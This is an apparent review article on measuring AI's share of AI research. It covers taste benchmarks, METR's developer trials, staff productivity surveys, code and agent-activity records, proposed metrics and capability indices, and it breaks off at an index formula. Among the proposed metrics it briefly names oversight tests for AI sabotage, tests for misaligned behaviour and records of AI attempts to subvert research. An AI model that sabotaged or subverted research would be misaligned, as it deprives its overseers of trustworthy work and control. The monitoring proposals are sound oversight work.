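*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model designs experiments on a fixed problem, while a separate agent writes the code. A model gets an efficiency rating of 2 if its experiments need half as much compute as an expert's to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 2.3 across eight problems, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency ratings have doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, when calculated from the models' final scores instead, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

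### The argument over taste

Researchers call this kind of judgment "taste". *You can't skip exploration* defines it as a learned feel for the value of information, roughly a sense of which experiment would teach you the most. Sherburn's definition also includes picking interesting problems, which TasteVal leaves out.

Anthropic acknowledges the objection that choosing problems may be the most important part of research. It replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic argues that Claude could do this work even if it never learns to choose problems well, with each researcher directing far more of it than before.

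This is a good argument as long as people can tell without much effort which work has gone wrong. It took experts to establish that the CRUX papers were poor, and Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully. A researcher who directs ten times as many projects may spend most of the week checking them.

Anthropic also suggests that AI may lack taste for a while and then acquire it, as it learned to explain jokes. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) offers some evidence from political science. Nineteen models proposed studies, and graders compared the proposals with published work by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports that the graders preferred GPT-4's study designs 9% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 93% of the time. Only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder at choosing questions.

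The human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model should learn from them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* uses a more objective measure, how quickly a paper gathers citations, but papers can also do well on it because their topics are fashionable. AI companies get a more useful signal when they find out whether a research direction led to a better model, though this can take months and a lot of computing.

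### From theorems to experiments

AI's record in mathematics is much stronger. In November 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released papers that settled the sunflower conjecture, about patterns in collections of sets, and gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, according to *Research* from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and the number of steps the new algorithm takes doesn't grow with the size of the numbers involved. Systems that can do this probably have some creativity and can sometimes abandon a dead end.

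But mathematicians had already established that these problems were worth solving, and a proof is either valid or not, so an AI can make a thousand attempts and keep the one that passes the check. In AI research, keeping the best of many attempts can produce a false result. Suppose a new training method is no better than the old one, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will, on average, look almost 1.9 points better than the old method's average.

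Success in mathematics is therefore most likely to carry over to the parts of AI research where tests take few resources and chance has little effect, such as making code faster. It is weaker evidence about work like Epoch AI's task, where each attempt takes a lot of resources and a lucky result can look like progress, and weaker still about choosing what to study. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at the leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving results on a fixed metric. Without knowing that split, nobody can use proved theorems to estimate how much AI research AI can do.

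## Controlled trials and staff surveys of researcher productivity

We can learn little from papers that agents write alone about the more common arrangement, in which a researcher works with AI all day. The usual measure there is uplift, which is how much AI raises people's productivity. Estimating it requires a comparison with work done without AI. In a randomised trial, people do some of their tasks unaided, while in a survey they imagine how they would have done without AI. The two methods have given very different results. The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down, while Anthropic's research staff estimated about a year later that it had quadrupled their output.

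### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

Earlier field experiments found that AI raised programmers' output by 14–51%, but they measured output in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). AI can raise all three counts without helping programmers get more done, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which reports a trial for METR, avoided this problem by defining the tasks in advance and measuring how long they took.

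The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. METR paid them $150 an hour and collected results on 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. On tasks that allowed AI, the developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude models of early 2025.

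The effect of AI is the change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce the time tasks took by 24%, while experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

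The measured slowdown is now out of date, since it came from models that are several generations old. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and had high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. The gap between belief and measurement remains more relevant, because it concerns how well people can judge their own speed. Even experienced programmers who had just finished the tasks thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

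### Developers who wouldn't give up AI

In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second trial with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
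| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and even the most favourable end, a 38% cut in time, would make a developer only 1.6 times as fast. METR still thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers kept the work that AI helps with most out of the trial. More developers refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

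Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the developer leaves the long task out of a trial, even a perfectly run trial of the other nine will find no effect.

METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Some didn't finish the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure the gain reliably.

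The first trial had the same weakness to some degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to estimate how much the missing work might matter. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the work was missing and that this half resembled the most favourable results in the sample. TFD acknowledges that such calculations can't correct for tasks that nobody observed. A task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two is far outside the range of the sample's results.

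Each of METR's possible remedies has a drawback. If each developer had to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, they couldn't withhold individual tasks, but even more developers would refuse to join. Giving everyone set tasks would also prevent withholding, but the tasks would no longer be the developers' own work.

As a cheaper alternative, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared that with the time its staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR presents this method as giving an upper limit on productivity gains, because people tend to give an agent the tasks it speeds up most, including some they would never have done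 by hand.

### Three meanings of "four times"

A researcher who says that AI makes her four times as productive could mean that she finishes the same tasks in a quarter of the time, completes four times as many tasks, or produces work worth four times as much. These three measures can differ widely once AI changes which tasks are worth doing.

Suppose that before AI, a researcher ran ten experiments in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. She could also have built small tools, such as interactive charts of her data, but each would have taken four hours and been worth only a fifth as much as an experiment, so she built none. With AI, an experiment takes three hours and a tool takes 20 minutes. She still runs ten experiments, which now take 30 hours, and builds 30 tools in the remaining ten hours.

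| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the old tasks (10 experiments) | 40 hours | 30 hours | 1.3 times |
| Time for the new tasks (10 experiments, 30 tools) | 160 hours | 40 hours | 4 times |
| Tasks completed in a week | 10 | 40 | 4 times |
| Value of a week's work, in experiments | 10 | 16 | 1.6 times |

She is right to build the tools, because an hour spent on them now produces more value than an hour of experiments. She could truthfully report a fourfold gain on either of two measures, although her work is worth only 1.6 times as much as before.

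METR (2026) argues that the same order holds more generally:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Uplift on old tasks underestimates the increase in value because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks overestimates it because it assumes that people would have done all of that work by hand without AI. The true increase lies between the two only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce the most value. For example, someone who builds tools because it is fun could produce less value than if they had kept to the old tasks.

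*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. If each tool in the example had taken 400 hours by hand instead of four, the uplift on new tasks would be about 300, but the uplift in value would still be 1.6. Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do a lot of only because AI has made it quick. One of them started making personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. This felt like a huge gain, but he had made almost none before, which suggests that he didn't value them much.

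### What staff report

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. For most kinds of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. They also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without it. This 27% included dashboards, documentation and extra testing. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

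Anthropic argued that its staff might have avoided the slowdown seen in METR's trial because they had learned which tasks to give to Claude. They tended to keep for themselves the kinds of work where METR had found AI least helpful, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of a large project. This may explain some of the difference, but METR's developers were also free to do any task without AI, and they still lost time. Anthropic's staff may simply have had more practice with the tools.

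In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but respondents could still have counted extra tasks within a project, such as the 30 tools in the example. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have their new tasks in mind, which would make their estimates too high. Anthropic expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

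METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median estimate of AI's effect was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. One value question was how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, a team would have to hire as a replacement. If people spend some of the saved time on less important work, their answers should be lower for value than for speed.

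Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one clearly had agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that the quantity of this person's work had grown more than its value. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, so the respondents may be unusual.

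### Why trials and surveys disagree

The 2025 trial allows a crude correction for errors in self-reported speed. The developers believed tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the believed ratio was about two-thirds of the true one. If Anthropic's researchers misjudged their speed by the same proportion, their reported fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. But nobody has measured their error, which may be smaller because of practice or larger because of enthusiasm.

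Trials and surveys also cover different work. METR's trials include only tasks that people are willing to do without AI, so they tend to miss the largest gains. Staff answering Anthropic's poll about output can count everything they now produce, so its results may include gains of little value.

The trials and surveys disagree partly because they were done at different times. METR notes that most of the relevant trials took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more by itself. METR's trials also tested open-source programmers, so they can't confirm or refute what Anthropic's staff report about research.

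### Surveys as safety evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The argument rested partly on the claim that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers at Anthropic. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get estimates that match reality from surveys like this.

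Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". According to METR's updated review, one respondent never directly answered whether the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level employee within three months, given modest improvements to its software and tools.

METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research without replacing anyone, which the survey's question about replacement couldn't have ruled out. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence.

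Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question for the system card of Mythos Preview, which describes its tests of the model. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all technical staff who agree with those four could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings, but if a company has them only with people who give worrying answers, they can only make the results less worrying.

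METR recommends larger samples, more detailed answer options, and questions about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more objectively than the staff who use the tools.

### If the fourfold gain were real

The Mythos Preview system card reported the poll's average productivity gain, about fourfold, and said this was consistent with Anthropic's own experience of the model. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes a real fourfold gain to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical employees work four times as fast without AI at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. This is a bigger gain than having four times as many employees.

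Faster staff still have to share the same computing power for experiments, so Greenblatt uses this formula:

speed of research = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast.

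Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as dramatic acceleration, so this would be close to its threshold. But the system card put the uplift needed for a doubling at roughly ten times what Anthropic had observed, or about 40, while Greenblatt's formula requires only 5.3. Either Anthropic has a very different model of research or, as Greenblatt suspects, the fourfold figure from its poll doesn't measure what he means by uplift. His own guess for the uplift is 1.55, which by his formula would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If he became convinced that the true uplift was fourfold, his median forecast for the automation of coding would shorten from four years away to 1.3.

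The argument shows that much depends on the definition, but not that the poll was wrong. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent for staff speed and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1. At the low end, Anthropic's staff could be four times as fast while progress sped up by only a third. Greenblatt also has low confidence in his figure of 1.55. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, and the company has since given more detail in a system card.

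### Working back from the code

Kwa reaches a higher estimate without relying on self-reported productivity. He starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. In his simplest model, the value of research is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. If other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Amdahl's law, which assumes a stricter bottleneck, would limit the gain to a factor of 2.

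The result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the simplest model assumes.

| How well code can replace other work | Speed-up in coding needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (simplest model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers soon have enough of it and spend their time elsewhere. Coding must then have become extremely fast to produce an eightfold rise in code, and this frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speed-up in coding explains the same rise.

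The quality of the code affects the result much more. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, its real output of code has risen about 4.4 times. Kwa's model then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1, allowing for AI speeding up important code less than routine code. The uplift could be lower if staff are writing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before, or coding more than they should because they enjoy it. But Kwa also assumes that AI doesn't help with work other than coding, which may make the estimate too low. Weighing all this, he estimates an uplift of about 2.5.

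By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, so Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement that the pace had not doubled. Kwa's estimate is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate of the uplift. In Kwa's simplest model, an uplift of 1.55 would mean that eight times as much code has only 2.4 times the value. Anthropic could investigate this by asking its engineers how much of a random sample of their recent code they would have thought worth writing by hand.

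## Company records of code, agent activity and spending

AI companies' systems automatically record who made each code change, what agents did, and how much was spent on chips. Collecting these records takes less of people's time than running trials and surveys. The records can cover every employee on every day, and they don't depend on anyone remembering how fast they worked. But most of them count things that AI has made easy to produce, so interpreting them is harder than collecting them.

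### Who wrote the code

The best-known record is the share of new code that AI wrote. Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic rose from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and according to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

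The 90% figure doesn't imply that Claude now does nine-tenths of the coding that people used to do, as a rough calculation from the two sets of figures shows.

| | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 | 8 | 45 |
| Claude's share | Close to zero | 80% | 90% |
| Code left for people to write | About 1 | 1.6 | 4.5 |

If these figures were exact, people would be writing over four times as much code by hand as in 2024. They probably write much less, because both shares are minimums and one Anthropic employee reports having written no code for about five months. But even if engineers wrote as much code by hand as in 2024, Claude's share would reach 98% once the total had grown 45-fold. A company could better show that AI has replaced its engineers' coding by publishing how much code they still write.

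The jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter is also suspicious. The two figures may not be comparable, since one describes the typical engineer and the other may be an average, which a few people running huge numbers of agents could raise. If they are comparable, Kwa's simplest model, which gave an uplift of 2.8 for an eightfold rise in code, would now give 6.7. It is easier to believe that the average line of code became less valuable than that researchers' productivity more than doubled in three months.

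People can't be reviewing all this code the way they used to, either. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and a colleague checked them in half an hour. Checking 45 times as much code at the same speed would take more than 22 hours. Anthropic now has Claude look for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes before they are final. The company calculates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. People or other tests would have had to find the rest.

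According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but Google reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. A person can steer a change even when an agent writes all of its code. Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

The other 12% is a poor measure of how much of its work Google has automated, because every change counts equally and agents probably get the most freedom with trivial ones, such as corrected typos. "Steering" could also mean anything from one sentence of advice to a day of close supervision.

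### One setting and 800 fixes

Two of Anthropic's examples show that the amount of code is a poor measure of its value. In the first, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days, but would add little to a count of lines of code. In the second, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have been done.

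Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding. But METR's 2025 trial suggested that AI can produce wordy code even when nobody wants it. Many Anthropic employees thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all employees agreed. If those who saw this change are right, the average quality of a line has changed as well as the number of lines.

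Epoch AI estimated effort instead of counting lines in an analysis of engineers' work on Codex. Three models from different companies read the description of each code change and a sample of the code, then estimated how long the work would take a person. Epoch AI used the middle estimate and divided the hours among the people and days involved. This method properly counts the work behind the debugging flag if the description explains how hard the flag was to find. Using models from three companies also reduces the chance that one model's biases will distort the result.

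However, it would count the 800 fixes as four years of work, regardless of their value to Anthropic. Uplift on new tasks has the same problem. The judging models are also given only one change at a time, so they can't detect code that has already been counted elsewhere. Epoch AI removed six of its 7,524 changes for this reason, and the trend stayed the same.

### What an agent-workday is worth

Logs of agent activity cover work that never becomes code, such as monitoring a training run. OpenAI used such logs to calculate that its agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes, 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours of human work. Four agents running in parallel for a little over six hours would reach that total.

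An agent-workday could be worth less or more than a human workday. The total includes the time of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, and all time spent on dead ends. But agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can complete, so an agent may get more done in an hour than a person.

By October, agents at OpenAI were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to the leading agents. The median answer was 40%.

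If an agent-workday were worth a human workday, a researcher with agents would do the work of 6.7 people. A team with agents could then give up 85% of its members and still do as much work as the full team without agents. A team that would give up only 40% is acting as if each person with agents did the work of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, people without them. The extra 0.67 comes from 5.7 agent-workdays, so each is worth about 0.12 of a human workday, or roughly an hour.

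This estimate depends on answers to a hypothetical question, and respondents may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even in theory. It is also too low if they assumed they could keep using older agents for free. But their answers would have to be very wrong for an agent-workday to be worth nearly as much as a human workday.

### Hours, dollars and text

OpenAI also values its agents' work at the prices it charges outside customers. This dollar value grew much faster than the agents' running time.

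| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher, average | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.8 times |
| Daily use at list prices, median researcher | More than $600 | $2,400 | Up to 4 times |

Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with a median. In August the top tenth of users were using more than $7,000 a day, over ten times as much as the median researcher. If ordinary users then began to catch up, the median would have risen faster than the average. Researchers may also have switched to more expensive models, or their agents may have produced more text per hour.

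List prices also don't show what OpenAI spends to run the agents, as The Rundown AI notes. If OpenAI halved its prices, its researchers' recorded use would halve too, even if they kept running just as many agents.

Emberson looked at the same dollar measure in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI. Monthly doubling fits the rise from $600 to $2,400, but it can't last long, because after another year the median researcher would be using almost $10 million of agent time a day.

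Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted tokens instead, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, so much of the growth is not specific to AI research. OpenAI's staff had largely switched from ChatGPT to Codex for their work. Codex is an agent that writes commands, reads the results and tries again, so it probably produces far more text than a chatbot would for the same request.

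OpenAI's breakdown of agent activity by Epoch AI's six stages also measures text, and high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of it. It may be better to judge whether AI influences the important decisions by starting with a finished model and asking where its ideas came from. OpenAI did this in interviews for its November post. Staff credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. The interviews covered only some of the ideas, and staff may misremember who thought of what, but they are evidence of a change that a count of text would almost certainly miss.

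### Success rates and the research intern

A more direct measure is how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. An AI classifier uses the session logs to judge whether tasks succeeded.

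The Rundown AI warns that researchers were also delegating a different mix of tasks by October, which could explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large, because agents' success varies a lot by type of task. Udinmwen reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running models after training). An agent given only these two kinds of task would succeed 36% of the time if a fifth of them were checks, and 52% of the time if half were, without having improved.

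OpenAI could separate the two effects by having new agents repeat a fixed sample of old requests. It could also recalculate the October success rate using March's mix of tasks, if it has enough tasks of each kind.

These success rates help explain what OpenAI meant when it announced in September that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or require the system to choose its own tasks or work without help.

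That makes the milestone easier to reach than it may sound. In October, after the announcement, agents still failed or needed help on 65% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks that take days are presumably harder. An AI intern that needed this much help could still be very useful, because people can give it many tasks at once and discard the failures. But reaching the milestone shows that AI can do some multi-day tasks with human direction. It doesn't show what share of OpenAI's research AI does.

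OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", again under human supervision. Alignment means making AI systems behave as intended. The description is broader than the one for the intern but no more precise about how often the system must succeed or how much supervision it may need. Without a stated test, outsiders could find the 2028 announcement as hard to check as this one.

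### Fourteen metrics

Companies choose which records to publish, so they can stop publishing a figure when it becomes awkward. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a standard set of fourteen metrics in four groups. The metrics include measures of how much of AI research is automated, the pace of progress and how well people oversee the work.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tests; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
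| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisational | Headcount and performance; uses of computing power; capital share of spending; permission lists |

To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that monitors the screen and sorts activities into categories. Some categories cover the research itself, such as writing code or analysing results, and others cover work with AI, such as instructing an agent or checking its output. A large shift from research to supervising AI would be strong evidence of automation. But the software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, and it couldn't distinguish an hour spent supervising ten successful agents from an hour spent correcting one that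 keeps failing. Many people would also dislike having their employer record their screen.

Headcount is much easier to collect but harder to interpret. If AI lets fewer people do the same research, a company might shrink its staff. But as long as some essential work still needs people, they can become more valuable as AI does more, and the company might hire more of them. Chan and colleagues expect this to happen before full automation. Headcount could therefore rise during rapid automation, then fall suddenly when AI takes over the last tasks. They also suggest watching for a growing gap between the best and the average researcher, which could mean that some people have learned to get much more out of AI than others.

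Records of how a company divides its computing power could show how much goes to its own agents compared with training, experiments and customers. A shift from customers to the company's own agents would suggest more automation, while growth in both could just mean that the company was getting bigger. The comparison can still mislead, because the internal share also rises if customers leave.

Safety measures can also change how a company allocates its chips. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who saw only the allocations might mistake the effect of the security restrictions for a change in OpenAI's research priorities.

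Permission lists record what AI systems may do without human approval, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model. These lists should be easy to compile, since companies have to make these decisions anyway. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. A permission list would show that deployment needs approval, but not whether the engineer spends an hour or five seconds on the decision. If approval becomes a formality, the work is more automated in practice, but the list stays the same.

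### Capital's share of the budget

Economists call machines and equipment capital, and the capital share of AI research is the part of its cost that goes on computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research costs × 100

As AI replaces human work, companies should spend less on salaries and more on the chips that run the AI. They already track these costs for budgets and taxes, so the share of spending that goes to each is easy to calculate.

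Suppose a company spends $60 million a year on computing power for research and $40 million on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 60%. In the table, automation means that AI does $20 million of the $40 million worth of work, and the agents need $10 million of extra computing power at the original prices.

| What changes | Computing | Staff and other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
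| Nothing | $60m | $40m | 60% |
| Automation | $70m | $20m | 78% |
| A bigger training run, no automation | $140m | $40m | 78% |
| Chips cost twice as much, no automation | $120m | $40m | 75% |
| Chips cost half as much, no automation | $30m | $40m | 43% |
| Automation, and chips cost half as much | $35m | $20m | 64% |

Automation and a bigger training run produce exactly the same capital share. More expensive chips raise it almost as much, even though the company does the same research with the same people. When chips become cheaper while AI takes over half of the staff's work, the share rises by only four points, so anyone tracking only the share would miss most of the change.

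The chip-price examples assume that the company keeps the same number of chips. If prices halve and it buys twice as many, its computing costs and capital share stay the same. A bidding war for famous researchers would raise salaries and push the capital share down, even if AI were taking over more of the work.

Two adjustments would make the measure more useful. The company could calculate each year's share using the chip prices and salaries of one base year, which would bring the share in the last row of the table back to 78%. It could also report spending on its own agents separately, in line with Chan and colleagues' recommendation to combine the capital share with the distribution of computing power. In the example, automation adds $10 million of agent costs, while the bigger training run adds none. Even then, higher spending on agents could mean more waste instead of more automation.

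### Who can see the records

Outsiders can estimate a few of these metrics. Chan and colleagues mention counting researchers through LinkedIn and using public information on spending to estimate how companies use computing power. Companies would have to disclose the rest, and they have good commercial reasons not to. A detailed breakdown of computing power would show competitors how much a company has and what it is prioritizing. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for pretraining, though the European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure.

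Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report the sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, and that governments might publish only combined figures for the industry. This would protect trade secrets but could hide the company where AI does the largest share of the research. If AI did 20% of the research at four companies and 80% at a fifth, the unweighted industry average would be 32%.

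Companies also have reasons to distort the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that they might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while a company selling shares or coding agents would prefer a high number. Anthropic's figures of 90% and 45 times come from a document written for investors. The company has a strong legal reason to count correctly in such a document, but no legal obligation to choose the measures that are most informative about research.

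OpenAI argues that it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A legal duty would help most if it also standardised the definitions. OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. A company that left them out could report more agent-workdays per researcher from the same logs. OpenAI's tools change so quickly that its data cover most but not all agent use. An outsider therefore can't tell whether part of the growth comes from better record-keeping.

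Independent evaluators could settle such questions by examining the logs and running staff surveys to a common standard, as Chan and colleagues propose. The evaluators would also need permission to publish what they find. Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's October assessment because of Anthropic's redactions.

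## Changes in the pace of AI progress and the thresholds tied to them

If AI does a growing share of the research, AI systems should be improving faster than they used to. Measuring that pace doesn't require knowing who wrote the code or how long the agents ran. The pace also reflects delays that counts of code and agent-workdays leave out, such as waiting for chips or human review. But it also reflects extra chips, new staff and good ideas that have nothing to do with AI's share of the research.

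### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a change of pace, because models soon saturate it. A capability index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing people who have taken different tests. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

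score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

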